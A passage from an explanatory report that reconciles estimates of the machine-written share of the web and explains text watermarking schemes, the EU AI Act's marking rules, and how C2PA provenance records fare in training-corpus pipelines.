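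The machine-written share of all pages can rise even while the share of new articles stays flat. Suppose 10 percent of a crawl is machine-written, and new pages replace a fifth of the crawl each year. If half the new pages are machine-written, the total rises to 18 percent after one year and about 24 percent after two. But growth slows in this example, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it had sped up. Either pages are now turning over faster, or machine writing is still spreading among pages that Graphite leaves out, such as those of small businesses.

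Graphite suspects that publishers held back because machine-written articles do badly in search. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found little sign of a penalty in Bing. Among the top 20 results for how-to questions, mostly machine-written sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. Graphite's evidence concerns Google and ChatGPT, so both findings may be right.

Estimates also depend on what counts as an article. Graphite required a publication date and a hidden label that identifies the page as an article. Sites that want search traffic have good reason to add such labels. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) studied a different population, newspapers, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram rated 5.2 percent as machine-written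 and 3.9 percent as mixed. The combined share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller ones.

In those newspapers, Pangram flagged 8 percent of English articles and 31 percent of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, as machine-written. On the web as a whole, English pages have the higher share. The results don't conflict, because Spanish-language newspapers in the United States are a tiny and unusual part of the non-English web. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the detector's scores fell on average, which is evidence against machine translation as the cause of the 31 percent figure.

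| Study | What it counts | Shortest text | Corrected for detector error? | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in a crawl | 500 characters | Yes | 24% (33% in English), August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a crawl | None given | No | 10%, July 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English sites | 100-word paragraph | No | 35%, mid-2025 |
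| Graphite | New English articles | 100 words | No | 50%, early 2026 |
| Russell and colleagues | New US newspaper articles | None given | No | 9%, summer 2025 |
| He and Govindan | English sites that are mostly machine-written, by first capture | 15 pages of 200 tokens | No | 21%, early 2026 |

Weighting accounts for some of the remaining differences. Dolezal and colleagues took one page per site, so a dog-walking service's site counted as much as Wikipedia. Visokay and colleagues counted pages. If they had counted each domain once, their overall figure would have moved toward 27.5 percent, the figure for the least linked-to tier, which contains 90 percent of domains.

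Both estimates of 35 percent for new pages come from Pangram detectors, so they don't independently confirm each other. The newspaper results and most of the evidence behind the 24 percent figure also come from Pangram. If Pangram systematically misses one kind of machine writing, all four studies will miss it. Graphite provides a useful check because it used GPTZero and Copyleaks alongside Pangram, and all three showed a similar trend.

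The studies based on Common Crawl also miss some paywalled sites, which block its crawler, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Those sites' articles are presumably written by people, so the crawl may make the web look more machine-written than it is. The crawl lacks posts from most large social platforms too, so nobody can infer from these figures how many of those posts are machine-written.

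### Ten percent or thirty-three

The hardest figures to reconcile are Pew's 10 percent and the 32.8 percent that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages. Both describe Common Crawl in the summer of 2026, weight pages equally, and rely on the open Pangram. Pew published the raw flags, so the obvious possible explanation for the gap is the correction that Visokay and colleagues applied.

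Pew's detector flagged about 1 percent of pages in the crawls from before ChatGPT, which implies a specificity of about 99 percent. If 32.8 percent of pages were machine-written and the detector flagged 10 percent, then

0.10 = 0.328 × sensitivity + 0.672 × 0.01

and the sensitivity would have to be about 28 percent. The lowest figure that Visokay and colleagues report for this detector on any English benchmark outside its training data is 66 percent. With the 72 percent it achieved on RAID, Pew's 10 percent becomes 12.7 percent after correction. Their fitted model implies an even higher sensitivity on English pages after 2021, of roughly 93 percent, and at that rate the correction would leave Pew's figure almost unchanged. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3, which gave similar totals. Correction therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

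Short pages explain more of the difference between the two results. Visokay and colleagues excluded the 42 percent of captures without enough main text, whereas Pew's methodology mentions no minimum length. If English pages follow the overall pattern and the excluded ones contain no machine writing, the 32.8 percent of longer pages with machine writing make up only 19 percent of all pages. A detector that catches 72 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 14.5 percent of all pages. Pew's result of 10 percent is below the 13 to 19 percent that Visokay and colleagues expect, although they write that this range "brackets" it.

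Pages in two languages may account for a little more. Pew doesn't explain how it treated them, but if its sample included them, the expected figure drops from 14.5 to about 12.4 percent.

The rest of the difference may come from the settings. Pew chose a cut-off that made the open detector agree with Pangram 3.3, and at that cut-off the detector flagged about 1 percent of old English-language pages. Visokay and colleagues used a cut-off that flagged 4.5 percent, so theirs probably also catches more new pages that a model only lightly edited. Pew also ran the detector on each page's whole body text. In Common Crawl's text files, this often includes menus and footers, which may hide signs of machine writing in the article itself. Neither team reports results under the other's settings, so the size of each effect is unknown.

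Pew's two figures raise another problem. If the detector flags 35 percent of new pages and 1 percent of old ones, about a quarter of the pages must be new for it to flag 10 percent overall. Machine-written pages can't make up a third of a crawl if only a quarter of its pages date from after ChatGPT. Either the longer pages are much newer than the rest, or machine writing is more common on new pages with dates than on those without, or 33 percent is too high. The first two seem likely, and the third is possible.

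The comparison by domain is more reassuring. In the first half of 2026, Pew flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages and 4.6 percent of .org pages, a ratio of 2.0, and the other study's corrected estimates have the same ratio. Pew flagged 0.8 percent of .gov pages in that period, or about five of 669, too few to show a trend.

### From a crawl to a training set

None of these studies scored a released training corpus, and the machine-written share of a corpus can differ greatly from that of the crawl it came from, because filtering may keep machine-written and human pages at different rates. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the machine-written pages and a fraction *b* of the human ones, it multiplies the odds that a page is machine-written by *a*/*b*. For example, if 24 percent of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, a filter that keeps 40 percent of those pages and 20 percent of the human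 ones raises the share to 39 percent. Keeping only 10 percent of the machine-written pages would instead lower it to 14 percent.

Several common choices in building a training corpus probably raise its share of machine-written text. Builders who want an English corpus start from 33 percent instead of 24. Dropping short pages removes the group with the lowest estimated share. Long pages have about twice the share of short ones, and they also count for more in training because they contain more tokens.

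Using older crawls lowers the machine-written share. If the share rose linearly between the dates that Visokay and colleagues report, a corpus with equal numbers of pages from evenly spaced crawls between 2019 and 2026 would be about 6 percent machine-written. Choosing .edu and .gov pages would also lower the share, although few builders could fill a large corpus with them.

He and Govindan came closest to measuring how much filtered web text is machine-written. They took English pages from Common Crawl and removed those that failed the quality filter of Dolma, an open training corpus. They scored 15 of the remaining pages from each of 117,069 sites with Binoculars, and used the spread of scores to decide whether the site was mostly machine-written. They classified 2 percent of the sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 as mostly machine-written. The share rose to 25 percent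 for sites from the first half of 2025 and was 20.9 percent for those from early 2026.

So quality filtering still leaves many machine-written sites. But He and Govindan don't give the share without the filter, so we can't tell from their results whether Dolma's rules raise or lower it. They also treat their figures as lower bounds, because Binoculars misses text from many recent models. It missed all 67 sites that they built in September 2026 with the updated AI tool from Wix, a website company. Such misses may also explain the apparent drop after early 2025.

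Filtering also changes the detector's error rates. When He and Govindan tested their method on sites of known origin, it wrongly flagged 1.7 percent of human sites when they kept all English pages, and 0.12 percent after they removed short, low-quality and repetitive ones. The share of machine-written sites it missed fell from 13.7 to 1.5 percent. Applying the correction to a filtered corpus therefore requires putting the pre-2022 pages through the same filters before measuring the false-positive rate.

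Choosing sites by reputation or age can still let in machine-written text. Sixty-eight percent of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023. The address CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites kept their subject and named author but switched to machine-written text, so a list of trusted sites needs a date for each entry.

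The share of pages that are machine-written also does not show how few publishers may be behind them. He and Govindan traced 18 sites to a single advertising account. Together the sites had more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited all its articles to one invented author. A dataset builder who counted domains would mistake them for 18 independent sources.

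## Watermarks in generated text and the rules that require them

Nearly all of these estimates depend on detectors that infer authorship from style. A developer can provide more direct evidence by having its model leave a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its choice of words. Anyone with the secret key can then check a text for the pattern. Because the watermark is in the words themselves, it survives copying and pasting, as well as text extraction, which strips a web page of its signatures and hidden fields.

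Until recently, few developers watermarked generated text. Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* quotes an August 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) still listed the watermark as an unreleased research project. In August 2026, European Union law began to require machine-readable marks, and the largest companies started to add them.

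### Counting favoured tokens

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest scheme. Before the model picks a token, software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to split the vocabulary randomly into halves. It then makes the tokens in one half, called "green" tokens, more likely. The split changes with the preceding token, so no word is always green.

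The software multiplies the odds of green tokens by a fixed factor. With a factor of 7.4, a green word that was as likely as its only rival rises from 50 to 88 percent. If the model is 99 percent sure of a word that isn't green, a green rival rises only from 1 to 7 percent. The pattern therefore builds up mostly where the model had more than one likely word to choose from.

The detector uses the key to reconstruct each split and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. About half the tokens in unmarked text should be green by chance, so if *g* of *T* tokens are green, the score is

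*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

which is the number of standard deviations above the expected count. For 130 green tokens out of 200, *z* = 30/7.07, or about 4.24. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, an unmarked text has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of scoring that high.

That would be strong evidence about one essay, but a search of 1.6 billion unmarked pages at this cut-off would produce roughly 18,000 false alarms for a single key, and about 360,000 if it looked for the marks of 20 providers. Longer texts allow a much stricter cut-off. If 260 tokens out of 400 are green, the share is the same but *z* is 6, and a search at that cut-off would produce only one or two false alarms in the whole collection.

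The calculation assumes that each token is independent evidence. A page that repeats one slogan fifty times also repeats the slogan's chance matches and mismatches with the watermark, so a detector should count each combination of context and token only once.

Instead of watermarking, a provider could run its model on a suspicious text and check how well the model predicts it, which is roughly what zero-shot detectors do. The software engineer Goedecke points out that this would be expensive and would flag people who write like the model. People are much less likely to reproduce a watermark's keyed pattern by accident, so watermark detection should also avoid the extra false alarms that some predictability-based detectors produce for people writing in a second language.

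### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces the fixed boost for green tokens with a tournament. In Raschka's outline, the key and the most recent tokens are first used to compute a seed, which is then used to compute a score for each candidate token. In a simple version, every score is 0 or 1. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.

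Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60 percent and "overcast" 40 percent. The key can assign scores to the two words in four equally likely ways.

| Scores from the key | Chance of "grey" | Chance of "overcast" | Average score of the chosen word |
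|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Both 1 | 60% | 40% | 1 |
| "Grey" 1, "overcast" 0 | 84% | 16% | 0.84 |
| "Grey" 0, "overcast" 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.64 |
| Average of the four | 60% | 40% | 0.62 |

Averaged over the possible scores, each word's probability is the same as it would be without the watermark. But the chosen words score 0.62 on average, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and averages them over the passage.

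A full tournament has several rounds, each with its own set of scores. Eight candidates form four pairs, the four winners form two pairs, and so on. Many rounds would require an enormous number of draws, but the software can calculate the effect of each round directly. If a token has probability *p* and score *v*, and all the tokens with a score of 1 have a combined probability of *G*, the round changes the token's probability to

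*p* × (1 + *v* − *G*)

One round raises the average score above 0.5 by a quarter of (1 − Σ*p*²), where *p* is the probability of each candidate token and the sum covers all of them. If the model gives one word a probability of 99 percent and a single alternative the remaining 1 percent, the average rises only to 0.505. Anthropic's example of a predictable word is "Mathematica" in the title of Newton's *Principia*, where no other continuation is right. Factual passages and code therefore carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

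### Which companies mark their text

Anthropic announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. The company applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. The watermark doesn't identify the user or the conversation.

By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, from Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 4.5 and the much older Opus 3. The marks apply whether people use the models through the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code, other companies' software connected to the API, or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words.

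OpenAI has been more cautious. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI would add its watermark, textGrain, to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can switch it on for some models, but OpenAI did not make it the default outside the EU. On 6 November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

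According to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Google was already using its SynthID watermark in most of its generated text by August 2026. The magazine also lists Meta and Microsoft among the companies that had agreed to the new European rules. A company's agreement doesn't show that its products already mark text, so a corpus builder should record when marking began for each model.

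### What the European rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text in a way that software can read, so that others can detect where AI was involved. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

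A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duty applies either way, and providers that don't sign have to show by other means that their measures are good enough. The Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July, including companies that only publish AI-generated content. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate.

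For most media, the Code requires both a watermark and signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. The Code exempts "very short text" and requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. The law firm Freshfields reads this as exempting anything under 200 tokens. Many product reviews and forum comments are shorter than that, so a provider could legally leave them unmarked.

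The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain who has to comply. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. A provider outside the EU is covered if people use its system's output in the EU. But a company that doesn't offer its system there should not be covered merely because some of the text ends up in the EU by accident. A web crawl therefore includes text from models that were never subject to European law.

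Article 50(2) also exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user gave them. Article 50(4) requires publishers to tell readers about machine-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a news site can therefore publish a fully machine-written article without a visible label. The article may still carry a watermark, because the model's provider has its own duty to mark it.

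China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, cover text. They require visible labels on certain kinds of generated content and hidden labels in file metadata, and they encourage watermarks without requiring them. A dataset builder who keeps only the main text will lose the metadata but may preserve a visible label if it is part of the article. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires marks in images, video and audio, but not in text.

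### What a mark can tell a corpus builder

A watermark detected by a strict test is good evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words. That evidence is more specific than a detector's score, and it could help with the hidden traits described earlier, such as a preference for cats passed on through lists of numbers. Random numbers leave a model plenty of choice, so such lists should carry a strong watermark.

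In Duranti's terms, a watermark identifies the writer of a document, not its author, and it doesn't show whether the document is true.

The absence of a watermark is very weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of the web was machine-written in the month the European rules took effect, so most of those pages must come from models that left no mark. Adding watermarks to an old model doesn't mark the text it has already written.

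Text from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will often lack a mark as well. The schemes above work in the software that picks each token, outside the model's weights, so whoever runs the model can leave the watermark out. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, but the rule is hard to enforce against someone running a model at home.

Editing weakens the mark quickly. If the choice of each token depends on the four before it, the detector can use a position only if all five tokens are intact. Changing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or 24 percent, of the positions usable. Heavy paraphrasing or translation by another tool can remove the mark altogether. Deleting a menu or an advertisement does little damage, since only the few tokens after each cut lose their context. The cleaning steps used to build a corpus should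 therefore leave most marks readable, as long as the builder checks for them before cutting pages into short pieces.

In OpenAI's own tests, as Rijo reports them, the detector, set to a false-positive rate of 1 percent, found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. When testers changed a quarter of the words, detection fell to 17 percent.

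A false-positive rate of 1 percent would be unusable for a whole crawl, because 1.6 billion unmarked pages would produce 16 million false alarms. A stricter cut-off would miss more marked text. If the scores of marked passages vary about as much as those of unmarked ones, the 80 percent figure implies that a typical marked passage of 200 tokens scores about 3.2 standard deviations above the unmarked average. At the cut-off of 4.24 used above, the detector would find only about one in seven of these passages and about two in five 400-token passages. These are rough estimates, and the detector should do much better on full-length articles.

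Detectors that work without a mark are optional under the Code because its drafters did not consider them mature enough. The published figures cast some doubt on that judgment for text. Pangram 4's developers report error rates far lower than OpenAI's for short passages, although the two tests used different texts. A detector like Pangram also needs retraining when new models appear, whereas a watermark detector keeps working as long as the provider uses the same scheme and key. But a builder who wanted to remove as much machine-written text as possible today would remove more with Pangram than with watermarks.

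### Who can check for marks

Each provider keeps its key secret because anyone who had it could write text that carried the mark and appeared to come from the provider's model. Unlimited access to a detector would also help people edit a text until the mark disappeared. A study for the European Commission (2026) therefore includes the difficulty of learning and forging a mark in its definition of reliability. It describes the existing techniques as promising.

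The European Commission's Code describes text watermarks as less reliable than other marks and lets providers restrict access to the detectors until better ones exist. Providers must still give verified experts with a legitimate need free access, with no limit on the number of requests. These experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, universities and civil society groups.

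Anthropic's detector is in private preview for these kinds of organisations and for some companies that have to check marks on their own Claude output. OpenAI decides on applications case by case, and its detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

An independent researcher auditing a published corpus might therefore get access, while a company building a commercial corpus has no clear right to access. The company would also have to send its documents to a competitor. To reduce that risk, the Code requires providers to use submitted text only for detection and delete it immediately. Even so, few companies are likely to upload an entire training corpus to a competitor's server.

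A provider with a watermark key can search its own training data for marked text without asking anyone. Anthropic can look for Claude's text in a new crawl, and Google can look for Gemini's, but a university or a small company building an open corpus cannot look for either. If filtering marked text turns out to improve models, restricted keys will give the largest providers an advantage.

An auditor must also send each text to every provider whose mark it might carry. The Code requires its signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a standard way to route queries to the right detector, add a public "signpost" to the text that shows which detector to use, or run a shared service. A signpost would be the most useful for corpora, because a builder could sort pages by provider without sending any to an outside service. But a public signpost would be easier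 to imitate than a secret mark, so the builder should confirm it with the detector.

The Code has two further requirements that would help with archiving. The first lets users request a digitally signed result containing a hash of the submitted text, the detector's identifier and a timestamp. An auditor can store this with the document, and others can later verify that the provider gave that result for exactly that text. The second requires a company that replaces its detector to ensure the new one can still read the old marks.

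### Why a person's draft may carry a mark

When someone asks Claude to correct the grammar in an article they wrote, Claude generates the whole article again, but it has almost no choice about most of the words because its task is to repeat them. Anthropic says the few corrections may not be enough to trigger the detector. Stan objects that the mark can still end up in proofread text, which the Act exempts. Both can be right, because the result depends on how much Claude changed and how long the text is.

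For example, suppose that under the green-token scheme, 65 percent of the tokens a model freely chooses are green, and half of the tokens it copies are green. The table gives the typical score for a text by the share of its tokens that the model freely chose.

| Share chosen by the model | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5 | 30 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 15 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.0 |

A lightly edited blog post would usually pass as unmarked, but a lightly edited report ten times as long would score 3.0, above the cut-off of about 2.3 that gives a 1 percent false-positive rate. A builder who deletes every marked document would therefore lose some long human documents because of a few hundred changed words. Scoring a long document section by section could help locate the edits, although each section would provide weaker evidence.

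Translation leaves a much stronger mark. Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an earthquake survivor's testimony that it translates into English should carry the mark throughout. Anthropic says a mark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects watermarks could become evidence in authorship disputes, where that distinction may decide the case. Settling that question would still require drafts and correspondence, like those in the Caine Prize review.

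### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Anthropic says on its help page that the watermark doesn't change the meaning, quality or readability of Claude's answers. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) holds the company to that absolute claim and calls it unacceptable for a tool to "sacrifice an iota of clarity" to hide clues about a text's origin. On this view, a watermark key should never affect the choice between "grey" and "overcast", because a careful writer chooses between them for a reason.

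Anthropic replies that such choices already depended on a random number before watermarking, and that the key only replaces the source of the randomness. It compares this to choosing moves in a board game from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. It also cites Google DeepMind's tests, in which ratings from Gemini users showed no statistically significant difference between marked and unmarked answers, and people who compared the two side by side saw no difference in quality. Anthropic's own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability.

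The objection is stronger against the green-token scheme, which raised the probability of an unsuitable word from 1 to 7 percent in the earlier example. The tournament leaves the probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible scores. User ratings can't rule out that some sentences came out slightly worse, but unmarked sampling also sometimes picks the weaker of two words. Anthropic's reply seems right for a single answer.

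A provider doesn't draw a new key for every answer, and as long as the key stays the same, the same few preceding words produce the same scores. If the scores favour "overcast" after a certain phrase, they will favour it in every answer that contains the phrase. No reader of one answer would notice, but a corpus with millions of answers could have slightly less varied wording than the model would otherwise produce. User ratings aren't designed to measure this.

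### Traces in models trained on marked text

A model trained on enough watermarked answers can learn to favor the same tokens the watermark favors. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. In its example, Bob fine-tunes a model on text from Alice's watermarked model, and Alice then finds weak traces of her watermark in Bob's model. If Alice's text has no watermark, detecting that Bob trained on it is difficult in the most realistic situations.

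*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that a test could detect watermarked text in a model's training data even when only 5 percent of that data carried the mark. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵, meaning that a model trained on no marked text would produce such a strong signal less than once in 100,000 tests. The strength of the signal depended on how robust the watermark was, how much of the training text carried it, and how the model was fine-tuned.

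An auditor can detect even a very weak preference by collecting enough output. Suppose Bob's model picks green tokens 51 percent of the time instead of 50. Nobody could detect this in one page, but about 45,000 independent choices would give a *z* of 4.24. The auditor has to remove repeated phrases first, for the same reason as with the slogan.

An auditor with access to a detector but not the key might be able to run a version of this test. At the same 51 percent preference, a detector set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts would flag about 2.7 percent of Bob's 400-token outputs, or around 270 in 10,000 instead of 100. Since the real false-positive rate may not be exactly 1 percent, the auditor should also run the detector on outputs from a model trained before the watermark existed and compare the two flag rates.

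This kind of test is valuable because it requires no access to the training corpus, which most companies keep secret. A positive result would mean that the corpus probably contained text from a particular provider's models, but it would not identify the documents or show how they got there. Bob may have deliberately collected Claude's answers or trained on an ordinary crawl from late 2026 that contained pages written with Claude. To distinguish these cases, the auditor would need to know how strong a trace an ordinary crawl leaves. The auditor could estimate this, for example, by training small models on known proportions of marked text.

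A negative result is harder to interpret, because Bob's model may have learned from unmarked machine-written text or from paraphrased marked text. The experiments also involved fine-tuning, which uses far less text than pretraining. In a pretraining corpus, one provider's marked text might make up much less than 5 percent, and the preferences created by different providers' keys would be mixed together. Whether a trace survives in such a corpus probably depends on how often the same short phrases recur in the marked text, since the model can learn a preference only for contexts it has seen many times.

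## Signed provenance records for text

A signed provenance record can hold more information than a watermark, including which program made a file, when, and what happened to it afterwards. Anyone can verify the signature without access to a company's detector, and the record can describe human work as well as machine output. But the record is separate from the words, so it is much easier to lose than a watermark.

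The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a Linux Foundation project. C2PA calls its records Content Credentials or manifests. Most are in photographs and videos, but version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), added a method for plain text files.

### From assertion to verification

C2PA (2025) divides a record into assertions, a claim and a signature. Suppose a local newspaper signs its article about the village festival.

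1. The newspaper's publishing software writes the assertions, which are statements about the file. Two are compulsory. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and labels any action that an AI system performed. The other, called the hard binding, contains a hash of the article.
2. The software lists the assertions in a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a private key. The claim covers the assertions, and one of those contains the article's hash, so the signature protects the article too.
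4. A certificate connects the key to its holder. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise sites. C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts to issue them.
5. A reader's software, the verifier, recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list.

A record without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. A timestamp lets a verifier confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the record was signed. The newspaper can add a timestamp after signing, but only before the certificate expires.

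A record can also list ingredients, which are other files that went into the article or a prompt that someone gave to a model. The ingredient files are usually missing from the finished article, so a verifier can't recheck them. The signing software therefore checks each one when adding it and stores the result.

### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the reader knows that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has since changed anything the hash covers. A trusted timestamp also shows that the article existed by a certain date.

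The signing key normally belongs to a product. Since version 2.0 (January 2024), the trust list has been intended for certificates issued to hardware and software, and the core standard doesn't attribute content to people or organisations, though separate extensions can add a name. C2PA's explainer gives the example of a reader who recognises a well-known publisher's record, but this works only if the record identifies the publisher.

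The record may also be incomplete. If a reporter cuts three paragraphs in a program that doesn't support the standard, no assertion will record the cut. According to the explainer, which uses the example of a cropped picture, whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the unrecorded edit.

C2PA is clear that provenance can't establish whether content is true. Provenance also can't establish that a person wrote the words. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, but a word processor receives the same keystrokes whether a reporter is composing a sentence or retyping one from a chatbot. The software could accurately record that the reporter created a new document, and sign it, even if a model had written every word.

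### Seals and registers

A medieval seal had similar limits. It connected a charter to the ruler or office that issued it, although a clerk had usually chosen the words. Anyone who had the matrix, the engraved stamp that made the impression, could seal a false charter, just as someone who steals a private key can sign a false record. When a pope dies, officials destroy his ring so that nobody can use it to seal documents. Certificate authorities revoke compromised certificates for the same reason, and C2PA recommends that the record include evidence that the certificate had not been revoked at signing.

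A signature that covers a hash of the text can detect tampering that a seal could miss. Forgers could detach a genuine seal and attach it to another charter, or scrape words off a sealed parchment. The signature fails verification if anyone moves it to another text or changes a word.

A digital signature is easier to remove than a charter's seal, though, because deleting the signed record leaves none of the damage that tearing off a seal usually does. An official register guarded against loss by keeping a separate copy, and C2PA allows something similar. Records can be stored in online repositories, apart from their files, an approach that C2PA's implementation guidance describes as useful for text. Software can find the right record through a watermark or a fingerprint, which is a set of features calculated from the content. Because a fingerprint also matches near-copies, it can show which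 signed article a page resembles, but not that the two are identical.

### Three ways to attach a record to text

On a web page, the record goes in the head, which browsers don't display. The specification prefers a link there to a separate file, but a script element can hold the whole record instead. According to writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, the documentation for a software library, the hash covers everything except the script element when the record is inside the page. When the page links to the record, the hash covers the whole page, including the link, so if someone changed the link to point to another record, the hash would no longer match.

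Source code, configuration files and other structured text can carry a marked block in a comment or in the settings at the top of the file. In writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, the block has the words "BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST" and "END C2PA MANIFEST" around either a web address or the record itself. A computer running the code ignores the comment.

Plain text has no head or comments to hold the record, so the standard uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors. These are invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the preceding character, such as a black-and-white or a coloured heart. A byte has 256 possible values, so software can write each byte of the record as one selector and add the invisible string to the end of the text. Encypher, a company that maintains a library for all three methods and says it wrote the text specification, notes that these characters survive copying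 and pasting. But the specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*.

The invisible string can be longer than the article. A typical record is kilobytes in size, according to C2PA. A 5-kilobyte record would need 5,000 selectors, while a 500-word article has only about 3,000 visible characters. The selectors would take up nearly 20 kilobytes because most need four bytes each.

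A copy of the whole article includes the record. A copy of only the last paragraph may include it too, but the hash will no longer match the text. A paragraph copied from the middle has no record.

### The Unicode objection

Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the problem with the committee that maintains Unicode in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background paper dated 13 January. They argue that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that breaks the standard. Unicode has binding rules for how a selector may combine with another character, and a long string of selectors that encodes a file violates them. They also note that the section containing these rules doesn't explicitly mention conformance, and ask whether the standard is clear enough. They make no proposal.

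The committee had already discussed a proposal for two control characters that would declare AI involvement in plain text. It generally agreed with reviewers who said that this information belonged in higher-level markup and that the characters could disrupt text search and display. Constable and Hadley concede that this reply would not have been enough to answer C2PA, whose design is unlikely to cause either problem.

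They suggest that Article 50 may have made the scheme seem urgent. Under the European Code, a watermark alone is now enough for plain text, so model providers don't need invisible characters to comply.

The objection also matters to corpus builders, who have little reason to let a cleaning program keep thousands of selectors that don't select anything. If the selectors remain, a tokenizer that splits rare characters into bytes could turn the 5-kilobyte record into nearly 20,000 tokens of noise, attached to an article of about 700 tokens.

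### A signed page in a training pipeline

The table shows what happens to the festival article at each step of building a corpus. The result of each step depends on the software and its settings.

| Step | Record in the page's head | Marked block in a code file | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website software reformats the code | Hash fails | Hash fails | Usually no effect |
| Crawl | Script survives; a linked record needs its own download | Block survives; a linked record needs its own download | Record survives |
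| Text extraction | Record disappears | Usually no effect, since builders keep code whole | Record may survive, but the hash fails if any text is missing |
| Character clean-up | Record already gone | Hash fails if any byte changes | Record disappears or the hash may fail |
| Removal of duplicates | Builder may keep an unsigned copy | Builder may keep an unsigned copy | Builder may keep an unsigned copy |
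| Cutting into pieces | Record already gone | Block stays with one piece | Record stays with the last piece |

The hash can stop matching the page before the crawler arrives. writerslogic warns that this happens when a publishing system or delivery network changes quotation marks or removes spaces in the code. The newspaper therefore has to sign the page after every other program has finished with it.

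Extraction then removes the record along with the rest of the HTML head. Even a saved copy of the record can't verify the extracted text, because the record's hash covers the original page.

A record stored in invisible characters is more likely to get through, since it is part of the text. Before hashing, the software removes the record and converts the text to NFC, a standard form in which "é" always has the same encoding. The hash therefore still matches if a builder applies NFC. It no longer matches if the builder applies a stronger clean-up called NFKC, which turns "m²" into "m2", or replaces curly quotation marks with straight ones.

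A failed hash check is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Suppose someone has tampered with one signed page in a thousand, and website software has harmlessly reformatted 5 percent of the rest. Tampering would then cause only about 2 percent of the failures.

### Verify first, then store the result

A builder who wants to use these records has to verify them on the stored crawl response, before extraction. The result can then go in a field beside the text, where later cleaning won't affect it. The field should contain:

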